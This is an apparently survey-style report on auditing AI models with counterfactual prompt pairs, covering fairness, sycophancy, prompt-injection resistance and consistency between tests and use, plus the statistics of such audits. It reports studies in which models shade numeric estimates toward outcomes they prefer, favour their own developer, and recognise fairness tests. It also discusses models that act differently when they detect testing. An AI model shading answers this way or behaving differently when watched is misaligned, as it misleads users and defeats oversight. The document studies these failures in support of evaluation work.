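A mismatch is more informative if the correct answer is known to be the same for both inputs. If two answers violate a relation that the true answers must satisfy, at least one of them is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies this idea, which resembles metamorphic testing, to programs that evaluate chess positions or forecast events.

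When both questions in a counterfactual pair have the same single correct answer, the rate at which a model's answers differ sets a lower limit on its error rate. Suppose the answers differ in 20% of pairs. Each of those pairs contains at least one error, so at least 10% of all answers are wrong. But if the answers always match, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

A developer who relies on invariance alone may choose the wrong system. Suppose one medical assistant makes serious errors for 30% of men and 30% of women, and another for 2% of men and 4% of women. The first has no gap between the groups, but the second is better for both. Removing the second assistant's gap by making it worse for men would help nobody.

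The usual solution is to combine invariance with a measure of accuracy. Russell and colleagues train a classifier to minimise

average prediction error + λ × average unfairness,

where the unfairness of a prediction is the amount by which it changes beyond the tolerance, and is zero if the change is within the tolerance. The number λ sets the price of unfairness. If λ is zero, only accuracy matters. If it is too high, a constant prediction can become the best choice, since its unfairness is always zero.

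Veitch and colleagues observed this failure with a similar penalty. They trained a classifier to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither, and penalised it for relying on negation words such as "not". With a moderate penalty, accuracy rose greatly on the groups of examples where it had been lowest. When the penalty was too strong, the classifier gave the same answer to every input, and its accuracy on the worst group fell to zero.

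Invariance does not specify which behaviour is correct, which matters least when the requirement is that a model behave the same in tests and in use. A harmful model can meet this requirement, but a test for the harmful behaviour will reveal it. Invariance is meant here to make test results informative, and the tests supply the standard of good behaviour.

### The requirements must be compatible

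Exact invariance is transitive. If the output for prompt A must match the output for B, and the output for B must match the output for C, then the output for A must match the output for C, even if nobody intended to compare A and C. A specification can therefore require many more matches than it lists.

Take a medical question, and four remarks that a user might add:

1. "I think it's B."
2. "My brother thinks it's B."
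3. "My doctor thinks it's B."
4. "The clinical guideline says it's B."

If a specification treats each change of source as too small to matter and requires exact invariance at every step, the model must give a clinical guideline no more weight than a guess. To avoid this, whoever writes the specification has to decide where in the list an opinion becomes evidence.

Fairness requirements can conflict in the same way when experts disagree about causes. Suppose one expert thinks that an applicant from group A would have had two more years of experience if they had been in group B, and another thinks three more. An employer wants a scoring system that is fair according to both. An applicant from group A with three years of experience must then get the same score as applicants from group B with five years and with six, so five and six years in group B must score the same. The same argument applies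 at every starting point, so the score cannot depend on experience at all.

Russell and colleagues point out that as one adds causal models, eventually only constant predictors are exactly fair under all of them. Two models can be enough. Their example is a university that selects students for an honours programme by predicting who will graduate on time. People might disagree about whether race affects study time only through the need for a paid job, and about whether study time should count as a student's own achievement. Each view implies a different set of counterfactual pairs.

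Allowing small differences makes these requirements easier to combine. If the two experts' requirements each allow a difference of up to 0.02, the scores for five and six years in group B may differ by up to 0.04, so experience can slightly affect the score.

The same flexibility weakens the guarantee. If each edit to a prompt may change the probability of an outcome by 0.02, ten edits in a row may change it by up to

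10 × 0.02 = 0.2.

For example, changing an applicant's name, address, school and seven other details might each lower the chance of an interview by two percentage points. Each edit would pass a test that allows a two-point change, but all ten together would lower the chance by 20 points. To guarantee a total change of no more than two points, the employer would have to limit the effect of each edit to 0.2 points or test all ten changes together.

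These sums work for total variation distance but not for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Under that divergence, ten steps of less than 0.02 each can take a model from never choosing an answer to always choosing it, so a tolerance that looks strict for one edit may allow a change of any size over ten edits.

Invariance may also conflict with other rules, and Silva notes that it is useful to know when no predictor can satisfy them all. For instance, a hiring system may have to ignore disability when it scores applicants but consider it when it arranges their interviews. Those rules are compatible only if the specification applies them to different outputs.

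### Someone must be able to vary the factor

A counterfactual pair needs two values of the excluded factor, but a tester can change only the outward signs of some factors, such as race or the fact that a test is taking place. The problem is even harder when the unwanted influence comes from inside the model.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) studies cases in which a model's own values influence its answer against the user's wishes. Values here are preferences that follow a general principle, such as favouring outcomes that are good for the world. Editing the prompt cannot set these values, so the study varied what was at stake in the answer.

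In one experiment, they asked for an accurate estimate of a quantity such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a friend and they had a bet, and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was not. A second version of the prompt swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's median estimate when nobody mentioned a bet, so a model that ignored the bet should land on the good side about half the time. The researchers calculated

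bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5).

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning roughly 90% of their estimates led to the good donation. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%. In one run, an estimate below 40 million spots would help the good cause. The summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows it moving from 54 million to 48 million, which it called its honest answer, and then to 36 million.

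This is good evidence that the stakes affected the estimates, since the number of spots on giraffes does not depend on a bet. It is weaker evidence about which value was responsible. When Betley and colleagues replaced the donation with a forfeit, in which the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked, the bias was at or near its highest in any version. The models may have been trying to do good, to spare the user embarrassment, or to bring about whichever result seemed preferable.

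The researchers also asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, and varied which company the user was considering investing in. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Some models read the question as partly about the named company, so the name could legitimately affect their answer. In a second version, the company was only tagged in a tweet, and the user asked whether *any* company would reach human-level AI using language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic.

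The absence of a bias is harder to interpret. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that GPT models may be better at keeping a preference for OpenAI out of their answers, or may have no such preference. Separating these explanations would require changing the preference while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Comparing Claude with GPT does not do this, because the two differ in many other ways.

In another experiment, the researchers first asked models to rate 100 leisure activities, and later to choose at random between two of them for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could consult a clock to help it randomize, and to 0.14 when it could flip a coin. This links the bias to a measured preference, but the ratings were also closely related to the model's judgement of what would be good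 for the users, so the choices may partly reflect concern for them.

All these tests rely on a feature of the prompt that should not affect the answer. There may be no such feature when a user simply asks for advice about investing in AI companies. Betley and colleagues suspect that values influence those answers too, but their method could not detect this influence.

Even if someone could change a model's values directly, requiring its answers to be invariant to all of them would be wrong, because a model that cares about accuracy should answer differently from one that does not. The requirement has to be limited to specific values that must have no influence, and it is easier to test if it is written in terms of an observable consequence of those values. For example, a tester can check "the estimate must not depend on who benefits from it" with two prompts that differ only in who benefits.

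### Verdicts on the four cases

Whether each property meets the conditions depends on how the requirement is written. The table covers the versions discussed in earlier sections and shows where a narrower version would do better.

| Condition | Fairness in hiring | Resistance to prompt injection | Freedom from sycophancy | Equal behaviour in tests and in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something relevant remains | Yes for a changed name; often very little if race or sex has shaped the whole résumé | Yes: the user's request and the text's legitimate content | Yes: the question and the evidence | Yes: the task |
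| The right output does not need the factor | Usually for a name; predictions may lose accuracy if they must ignore everything race or sex affects | Yes for actions that are never acceptable; no if a real approval should change the action | Yes if the opinion is not evidence; no if the user is likely to know | Yes, if permission and possible harm may still affect behaviour |
| A separate standard of correctness exists | Partly: records of job performance may themselves be biased | Yes: a list of forbidden actions and a check that the agent completed the task | Yes for facts; disputed for advice and matters of taste | Yes, if the test has a sound way to score behaviour |
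| The requirements are compatible | Only with some tolerance if experts disagree about causes | Yes, if the permissions do not contradict each other | Yes, once the author separates opinions from evidence | Yes, if "test" and "practice environment" are kept apart |
| Someone can vary the factor | The name, but not the person's race or sex | Yes, directly | The stated opinion, but not the private belief | Only the signs of a test |
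| **Verdict** | Coherent for signals such as names; the broader version needs strong causal assumptions | Coherent for forbidden actions, with explicit exceptions for verified information | Coherent for opinions that carry no evidence; otherwise the limit should apply only to excessive shifts | Coherent as an aim, but testers can check it only indirectly |

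## How is dependence estimated from pairs of prompts?

A tester can directly change a name, a stated opinion or an instruction hidden in a document. To estimate how much a model's output depends on one of these, the tester:

1. chooses the excluded factor, the observed outcome and the tolerance before seeing any results;
2. writes counterfactual pairs that differ in that factor and in as little else as possible;
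3. writes a baseline edit for each prompt, such as a paraphrase, that should not affect the outcome;
4. samples the model several times on every version;
5. measures how much the outcome changes under each edit;
6. compares the change from the targeted edit with the change from the baseline edit;
7. reports the difference with a margin of error.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a common shortcut of running each prompt once and comparing the two outputs. This can make random variation look like an effect.

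### Telling an effect from random variation

Suppose a model answers yes or no with equal probability, whatever the patient's sex. A tester who asks once about a man and once about a woman will then see the answer flip in half of the pairs (2 × 0.5 × 0.5), because the two answers are independent. If the tester takes 20 answers to each prompt, the two shares of yes answers will still differ by about 0.13 on average. Averaging the sizes of these gaps over more pairs of prompts won't bring that figure closer to zero, because sizes are never negative and so can't cancel out.

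A test's *noise floor* is the change it records when nothing relevant has changed. A tester can estimate it by running the same prompt twice. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) did this for 148 simulated conversations about opinions, and the two runs led to the same verdict only 79.1% of the time. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of a clinical agent that changed its action in 8.7% of reruns with unchanged input. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care but 17.9% for caution with controlled substances. A flip rate of 15% in an audit of opioid prescribing could therefore be entirely noise.

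A permutation test shows whether a gap is larger than random variation would produce. Suppose the model picks B in 8 of 20 answers to a plain question and in 14 of 20 after the user says "I think the answer is B". The tester pools the 40 answers, deals them at random into two groups of 20, and records the gap between the groups. After B such shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

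About 11% of shuffles produce a gap of 30 points or more, so 20 answers per prompt are too few to establish even an effect this large from one question. With 100 answers per prompt and the same percentages, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would produce a gap that large.

Rauba and colleagues extend the test to open-ended responses. They convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which lets them calculate how similar any two responses are. The test then compares how similar the responses to the original prompt are to one another with how similar they are to the responses to the edited prompt. A significant result indicates a shift in meaning, but the test will miss any shift that the similarity measure doesn't capture.

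### Every edit also changes the wording

An effect can exceed random variation and still have little to do with the excluded factor, because harmless changes of wording often affect a model's output. Yang and colleagues call an edit such as changing "he" to "she" a *compound treatment* because it changes the wording as well as the patient's gender.

One study tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 919 medical exam questions for which the patient's gender should not matter. Swapping the gender flipped 14.9% of the model's answers. Paraphrasing one sentence, which changed about as many tokens, flipped 14.1%. Most of the flips that a tester might have attributed to gender would probably have happened with any edit of that size.

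The remaining 0.8 points might be a small effect of gender or might be chance. If one treats the two rates as independent, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√[(0.149 × 0.851 + 0.141 × 0.859) / 919] ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the data are compatible with gender adding four points to the flip rate, or with it adding nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.8 points, a tester would need about

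n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.149 × 0.851 + 0.141 × 0.859) / 0.008² ≈ 30,000

questions, each with both edits. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes a calculation of this kind, and a simulation for cases where the two results are not independent.

The two rates are related because some questions are easy to flip with any edit. Yang and colleagues resampled whole questions, keeping both edits of each question together, which makes the estimate more precise. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% for the gender swap and 6.0% for the paraphrase. The difference would not be significant if the rates were treated as independent, but the paired analysis gave a one-sided p-value of 0.038. This is some evidence of a small gender effect in the larger model. For the smaller model, the paired p-value was 0.272.

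Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, an earlier study that had reported that patients' gender and writing style affected medical advice. They ran 120 tests, covering two Llama models, four kinds of edit, three yes/no questions and five measures of change. Only five results remained significant when they compared the edits with paraphrases of similar length. All five involved the smaller model and the edit that added expressive language, such as "really" and exclamation marks.

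This reanalysis used only 100 patient descriptions. By the formula above, if each edit flips about 10% of answers, a sample that size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about 12 points or more. Some of the other measures were more sensitive, but the result does not rule out modest effects. Yang and colleagues checked that their method could detect a large effect. When they asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's.

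They also tested MedPerturb's edits against random variation alone, using ten answers per prompt. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed a significant effect, but only two of those were also significant when compared with the paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference. Still, a tester who compared the edits only with reruns of the original prompt would have reported many effects that might be due to wording.

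### Measuring the change

Of the measures introduced earlier, the *flip rate* counts changed answers, while the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares their probabilities. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)],

summed over the possible answers k. A *signed regression effect* also records the direction of the change. For a yes/no question, one can measure it in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. The table compares the three measures for a model that always gives its more probable answer.

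| Change in the probability of "yes" | Does the answer flip? | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | No | 0.02 | −1.21 |
| 85% to 95% | No | 0.02 | +1.21 |
| 52% to 48% | Yes | 0.001 | −0.16 |

The flip rate counts only the smallest of the three changes. The divergence detects all three but gives the same value to opposite changes. The signed effect distinguishes opposite changes, but they can cancel in an average. A tester who wants to know whether a factor matters and whom it favours therefore needs both an unsigned and a signed measure.

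In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that the divergence detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed. But calculating the divergence requires the model's answer probabilities, which some companies do not provide. A tester can estimate these probabilities from repeated answers, although random variation then pushes the estimated divergence above zero even when the two distributions are identical.

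The signed measure was the most informative in a test of gender bias. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. They then swapped the gendered words and fitted the equation

change in log-odds of "professor" = β × d + error,

where d is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. For the larger model, β was about −0.5. A change of that size would lower a 50% probability of "professor" to 38%. However, the model was usually so confident that the change made little practical difference, and swapping gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. The bias was real and consistent, but it would matter mainly for biographies that left the model undecided.

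### Choosing a fair baseline

A baseline edit should change about as much text as the targeted edit. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 60% of the tokens in a patient's description instead of 5%, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%. A baseline that changes much more text than the targeted edit would therefore hide a real effect, and one that changes much less would exaggerate it. For example, the smaller Llama model's flip rate with expressive language was 26 percentage points higher than with one added irrelevant sentence, but only 17 points higher than with a paraphrase of similar length.

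Matching is difficult for long edits. When the targeted edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the intended length. A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and makes a real effect harder to detect. If the targeted edit only replaces a name, another name from the same group is probably a better baseline than a paraphrase.

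Comparing how often two edits change a decision can also hide a difference in direction. Suppose paraphrasing changes 14% of hiring decisions, half in the applicant's favour and half against, and replacing a man's name with a woman's also changes 14%, but always against the applicant. The flip rates are equal, but only the name change reduces the number of favourable decisions.

This weakens one of Yang and colleagues' findings. They reexamined DiscrimEval, a set of decisions such as whether to approve an application, using 70 scenarios and 14 changes to a person's race, gender or age. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, but none of the 14 changes produced shifts that differed significantly in size from those produced by paraphrases. The tests ignored the direction of the shifts. Paraphrases have no obvious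 reason to favour yes over no, so a consistent shift towards yes could be a real effect of race even if individual paraphrases cause equally large shifts. A test that compared direction as well as size would help to settle the question.

### Correcting for imperfect rewrites

Factors such as politeness and sentiment run through a whole text, so the tester has to ask a language model to rewrite the text to change them. That model may also fix spelling mistakes or tidy the format. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for these extra changes by rewriting the text twice. They developed the method for reward models, which score responses during the training of language models.

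Suppose W is the attribute under study, a response y has W = 1, and Re(y, w) is a rewrite that sets W to w. The obvious estimate of the attribute's effect on the score R is R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)). Reber and colleagues use

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

Both texts in the second formula have been through the rewriting model, so its usual side effects should cancel.

To test this, Reber and colleagues studied an attribute that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. The first rewrite removed the opening vowel but also corrected the spelling, and scored −5.6. The second rewrite restored the vowel, kept the correct spelling, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing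 the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across all the reviews, the estimate from comparing two rewrites stayed near zero even as the researchers added more mistakes.

The method provably works under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must be equally likely in both directions, and they must add the same amount to the score whatever the value of the attribute. The first assumption could fail if a rewrite loses information. For example, if changing a patient from female to male removes a reference to a past pregnancy, changing the patient back may not restore it. The method also can't separate the attribute from changes that always accompany it, so a tester needs to read some of the rewrites.

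### How many questions, wordings and samples?

Large numbers of pairs can make a result look more precise than it is. If a tester puts ten names on each of 100 résumés, the 1,000 pairs are not independent, because an unusual résumé affects all ten of its pairs. When pairs come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

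With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 pairs give about as much information as 180 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the standard error that accounts for such groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, using this formula raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Sampling more answers per question makes an average score more precise, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does, taking four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions still adds error. This error can be smaller when the tester compares two scores on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025)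 found that on a set of mathematics problems, much of the noise in such comparisons came from sampling answers, so extra samples were worthwhile.

Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeated sampling because, as Miller points out, it changes the behaviour under study. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from one third to one across true/false questions. Its average accuracy is 67%, but at temperature zero it would always give its more likely answer and score 75%. When the answer probabilities are available, a tester can use them directly and avoid sampling noise.

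Sharing random numbers between the two prompts in a pair, as described earlier, can also reduce the number of samples needed. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show, for comparisons between models, that sharing reduces the variance of the difference between two scores by twice their covariance. In the opening example, that variance is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45 with independent draws. With shared Gumbel noise, 30% of draws switch to B and the rest stay the same, so the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The tester therefore needs fewer than half as many samples for the same precision.

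More questions and samples do not remove the error that comes from using a single wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats the wordings in a test as a random selection from all those the tester could have used. In simplified form, for N questions and V wordings,

variance of the result ≈ (variance between questions)/N + (variance between wordings)/V.

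If the measured effect typically varies by three percentage points between wordings, a test with one wording has a standard error of at least three points, even with a million questions. Nine wordings would reduce that part of the error to one point.

The effect of wording depends on the task. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested how well models call software tools and found that harmless changes to the prompt caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning the same prompt. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, by contrast, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, and the choice of judge for 43.8%. A small pilot study that varies the wording and the judge, and reruns each prompt, can show where further effort would be most useful.

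The tester should also set some wordings aside until the end. If there is no real effect and the results are independent, someone who tries ten wordings has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one result significant at the 5% level. Writing the final wordings in advance and using them only once prevents the tester from choosing the one that happened to give the most striking result.

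### Errors by a model used as judge

Testers often use a language model to decide whether a response is flattering, harmful or correct. Suppose the true rate of flattery is θ. The judge detects a share q₁ of flattering responses (its sensitivity) and correctly clears a share q₀ of the others (its specificity). Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that the rate the judge reports is then

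p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

If the judge errs at the same rates on both versions of a prompt, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by J = q₁ + q₀ − 1, so these errors can shrink a real gap but can't create a false one. With q₁ = q₀ = 0.9, a true gap of ten points appears as eight.

Errors that differ between the two versions are more serious. Suppose 10% of responses are flattering whether or not the user gives an opinion, and the judge detects 90% of them in both cases. But when the prompt contains an opinion, the judge wrongly flags more responses, and its specificity falls from 95% to 85%. It will report flattery in 13.5% of responses without the opinion and 22.5% with it, a nine-point difference even though the true rates are the same.

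A tester can estimate q₁ and q₀ by having people label some of the responses, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, and then solve the equation for the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

Using one set of estimates for both versions can increase the error. In the example, correcting both rates with the average specificity of 90% would increase the false gap from 9 to about 11 points. When Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, a shared correction gave a confident result in the wrong direction, because the judge was much better at grading one model than the other.

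The safest approach is to have people label responses to both versions and to correct the judge's results for each version separately. Leaving out the correction is risky. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), 90% confidence intervals based on uncorrected judgements in some cases never contained the true value in repeated trials, while intervals from three correction methods contained it close to 90% of the time. If the outcome depends only on the response, the tester can also hide the prompt from the judge.

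### When the audit matters as much as the bias

Earlier research on charitable aid suggested that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using applications that differed only in the name, and asked for a rating, a yes/no decision or a ranking. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

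Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race was 0.049. The difference was not significant, so position may not matter more than race. But rotating the order still prevents testers from mistaking the effect of position for racial bias, as they could if they always listed the white applicant first.

Another problem with side-by-side comparisons was that the models always ranked applications equal when they differed only in a name, hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The ties therefore don't show whether a model would favour one group in an ordinary ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings by varying the quality of the applications and balancing it across groups. The models then volunteered that the request was a fairness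 test only 2% of the time.

A gap of 0.32 rating points attributed to rewording the instructions arose because the design mistakenly gave the groups different applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the gap fell to 0.01. Even a test with thousands of prompts can go wrong if the tester selects a subset without checking that the pairs remain matched.

To find out what their audit could detect, they also added artificial bias of known size to some rankings. They recovered 0.48 of an added 0.50 positions, but could not reliably distinguish an added 0.10 from zero. Further data on hiring ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions, which is below the largest penalty in the earlier research (0.067). The data on lending and triage were not precise enough to rule out a penalty of that size.

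An *equivalence test* of this kind checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a chosen tolerance. It is the right test for a claim of invariance because a nonsignificant result may come from a study that is too small. Young and Matthews used this approach to study pain treatment in 24 configurations of 17 models. Race and sex changed ratings of pain by less than one point on a ten-point scale in every comparison. But in their first study, of four models, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions to prescribe opioids.

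The model and its settings had a much larger effect than the patient's identity. Depending on the configuration, between 6% and 93% of responses gave the same white male patient a high opioid dose. A hospital therefore can't rely on an audit of another model, or of the same model with different settings.

### Auditing with fewer queries

Outside auditors often have to pay for each query and may face limits on how many they can send. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (*Audit Me If You Can*, 2026) reduce the number of queries by choosing each batch according to what the previous answers leave uncertain. They measure how much better a system ranks examples from one group than from another. For a filter that detects abusive comments, they estimate how often it scores an abusive comment above an acceptable one among comments about each group, then compare the groups.

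The method first trains two small models to reproduce the filter's scores on a small, varied set of comments. One model makes the gap between groups as large as the known scores allow, and the other makes it as small as possible. The auditor then queries the filter on the comments where the two models disagree most, and repeats the process until the largest and smallest plausible gaps are close.

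For a filter that the researchers had deliberately biased, the method needed 144 queries on average to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for a sample balanced across groups. Estimating it to within 0.05 took 80 queries instead of 452. The reduction was smaller for GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that the researchers had not altered. When that model identified people's occupations from biographies, the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748 to estimate the gap to within 0.02.

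These figures do not apply directly to counterfactual pairs. The method needs examples with known correct answers, and it measures a difference in accuracy between groups of real texts. A filter could rank both groups' comments equally well and still change its score when someone swaps the group named in a comment. An auditor could use a similar strategy to choose which pairs to test, but would have to correct for the selection. The most informative prompts may not be typical of those users write.

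## What can behaviour alone not establish?

An auditor who can run a model on any prompt can learn a lot about it. Regulators and researchers sometimes have only records of its past decisions, which are weaker evidence because nobody varied the excluded factor.

### Records of past decisions

An invariant predictor's outputs show certain patterns on ordinary data, even without counterfactual pairs. Veitch and colleagues derive these patterns and show that they depend on how the data was generated.

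Suppose a program predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and its predictions should not depend on the film's genre. The reviewer's rating shapes the text. If 80% of comedies and 40% of romances get a good rating, and the program is right 90% of the time for both genres, it will predict a good rating for 74% of comedies (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) but only 42% of romances. This gap comes from the difference in true ratings, so it isn't evidence against invariance. The right check is whether predictions are independent of genre *among reviews with the same true rating*.

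A program that predicts "helpful" votes from a product review is different, because the text influences the votes. If the reviewer's sentiment and the votes also share a common cause, such as the type of product, an invariant program's predictions must be independent of sentiment across all reviews. But if the website keeps only reviews that are positive, helpful or both, every negative review in the data is helpful, so even an invariant program will give negative reviews higher predictions on average.

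| How the data arose | What an invariant predictor must satisfy | Name in fairness research |
|---|---|---|
| The true label influences the text | Predictions independent of the factor among cases with the same true label | Equalized odds |
| The text influences the label, and the factor and label may share a common cause | Predictions independent of the factor overall | Demographic parity |
| The text influences the label, someone selected the data by factor and label, and nothing the factor affects matters to the label | Predictions independent of the factor among cases with the same true label | Equalized odds |

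The two conditions are generally incompatible, so an auditor who has the wrong causal diagram may condemn an invariant system.

A predictor that violates the right condition is not invariant, but one that satisfies it may not be invariant either. The data may omit some values of the factor, or a hidden common cause may mask its effect. For example, a program might penalise reviews for a cool tone, while experienced reviewers write both more coolly and more informatively. The penalty for tone could then cancel out the credit for information, so that scores appear unrelated to tone.

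The condition also describes groups, whereas strict invariance applies to each individual. Fawkes and Evans use a binary example to show how much the two can differ. Suppose a hiring system invites exactly half of the applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Every applicant belongs to one of four types, and the types are equally common in both groups.

| Never invited | Always invited | Invited only as a member of A | Invited only as a member of B | Same decision in either group |
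|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Every row produces the same records, with an invitation rate of 50% in each group. If p is the rejection rate and λ is the share of applicants who would never be invited, the share who would get the same decision in either group is

1 − 2p + 2λ.

With p = 0.5, the rate of agreement is 2λ, and λ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The records therefore fit any rate from 0% to 100%, and collecting more of them would not narrow the range.

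The range is smaller when one decision is rare. If the system rejects 10% of each group, at least 80% of applicants would get the same decision whichever group they were in. This limit comes from the rejection rate, and Fawkes and Evans prove that independence alone implies no limit.

A tester who can edit prompts avoids this problem by running the system on both versions of a résumé and seeing both results. This measures only the effect of the edit, not the effect of everything else that group membership may have shaped.

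### What a clean set of tests rules out

If a model reliably behaves differently on the two halves of even one pair, it is not exactly invariant. However many pairs match, the next one could still differ, though the matches limit how common such failures can be.

If a share π of all pairs fail, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent pairs is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave plausible at 95% confidence:

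π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is called the *rule of three*. With no failures in 3,000 pairs, the failure rate could still be about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to estimate failures in deployment, and cautions that the calculation assumes independent uses under fixed conditions. A tester would need about three million pairs without a failure to lower the limit to one expected failure in a million uses.

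Medical researchers face the same problem when a side effect does not appear in a small trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) considers a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with that treatment is below 31%, but not that the combination is harmless.

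The true failure rate may also be lower than the limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule can overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect. A model that passes 3,000 tests may have a failure rate of 0.1% or zero.

For a language model, a failure could mean that the two prompts, each sampled once, produce different answers. The average total variation distance between the two answer distributions is at most the rate of these failures, so the 0.1% limit also applies to that distance.

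These limits all concern an average over the pairs sampled. If only 30 of the 3,000 pairs are in Portuguese, the failure rate in Portuguese could plausibly be as high as 9.5%. Failures can also cluster in a few prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a safety test that ran each prompt three times. One model failed in about 32% of runs. Roughly two-thirds of the prompts produced no failures, whereas only about 32% would have if every prompt had carried the same risk. A user who needs one of the prompts that often fail may see a failure almost every time.

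The limit may not hold if ordinary use differs from the tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Suppose one model never fails, and another fails only under a condition that occurs in one in 10,000 test prompts but half of real ones. A set of 1,000 randomly chosen tests has only about a 10% chance of including the condition. Srivastava's theorem implies that any method of using these tests to estimate the failure rate in real use will be off by at least 11 percentage points, on average, for one of the two models.

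Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers often helps in practice, but not in the worst case. If the condition follows no pattern the tester can detect, every new prompt has the same small chance of meeting it. With ten thousand prompts, the tester would then find a one-in-a-million condition at most 1% of the time.

### Two models that pass the same tests

A stronger claim would be that a model is invariant on every prompt, including those nobody has tried. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that tests of behaviour cannot establish such claims under three assumptions:

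1. The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. Models can respond to signs that someone is testing them.
3. There are two possible models that behave identically in every situation the tester observes, but differently elsewhere.

Because the two models give every response with the same probability throughout the test, they produce every possible set of results with the same probability. A tester therefore cannot tell them apart by scoring the results differently or by repeating the same tests. The earlier proof about average scores also relies on two models with matching results, but this proof covers every statistic a tester could calculate.

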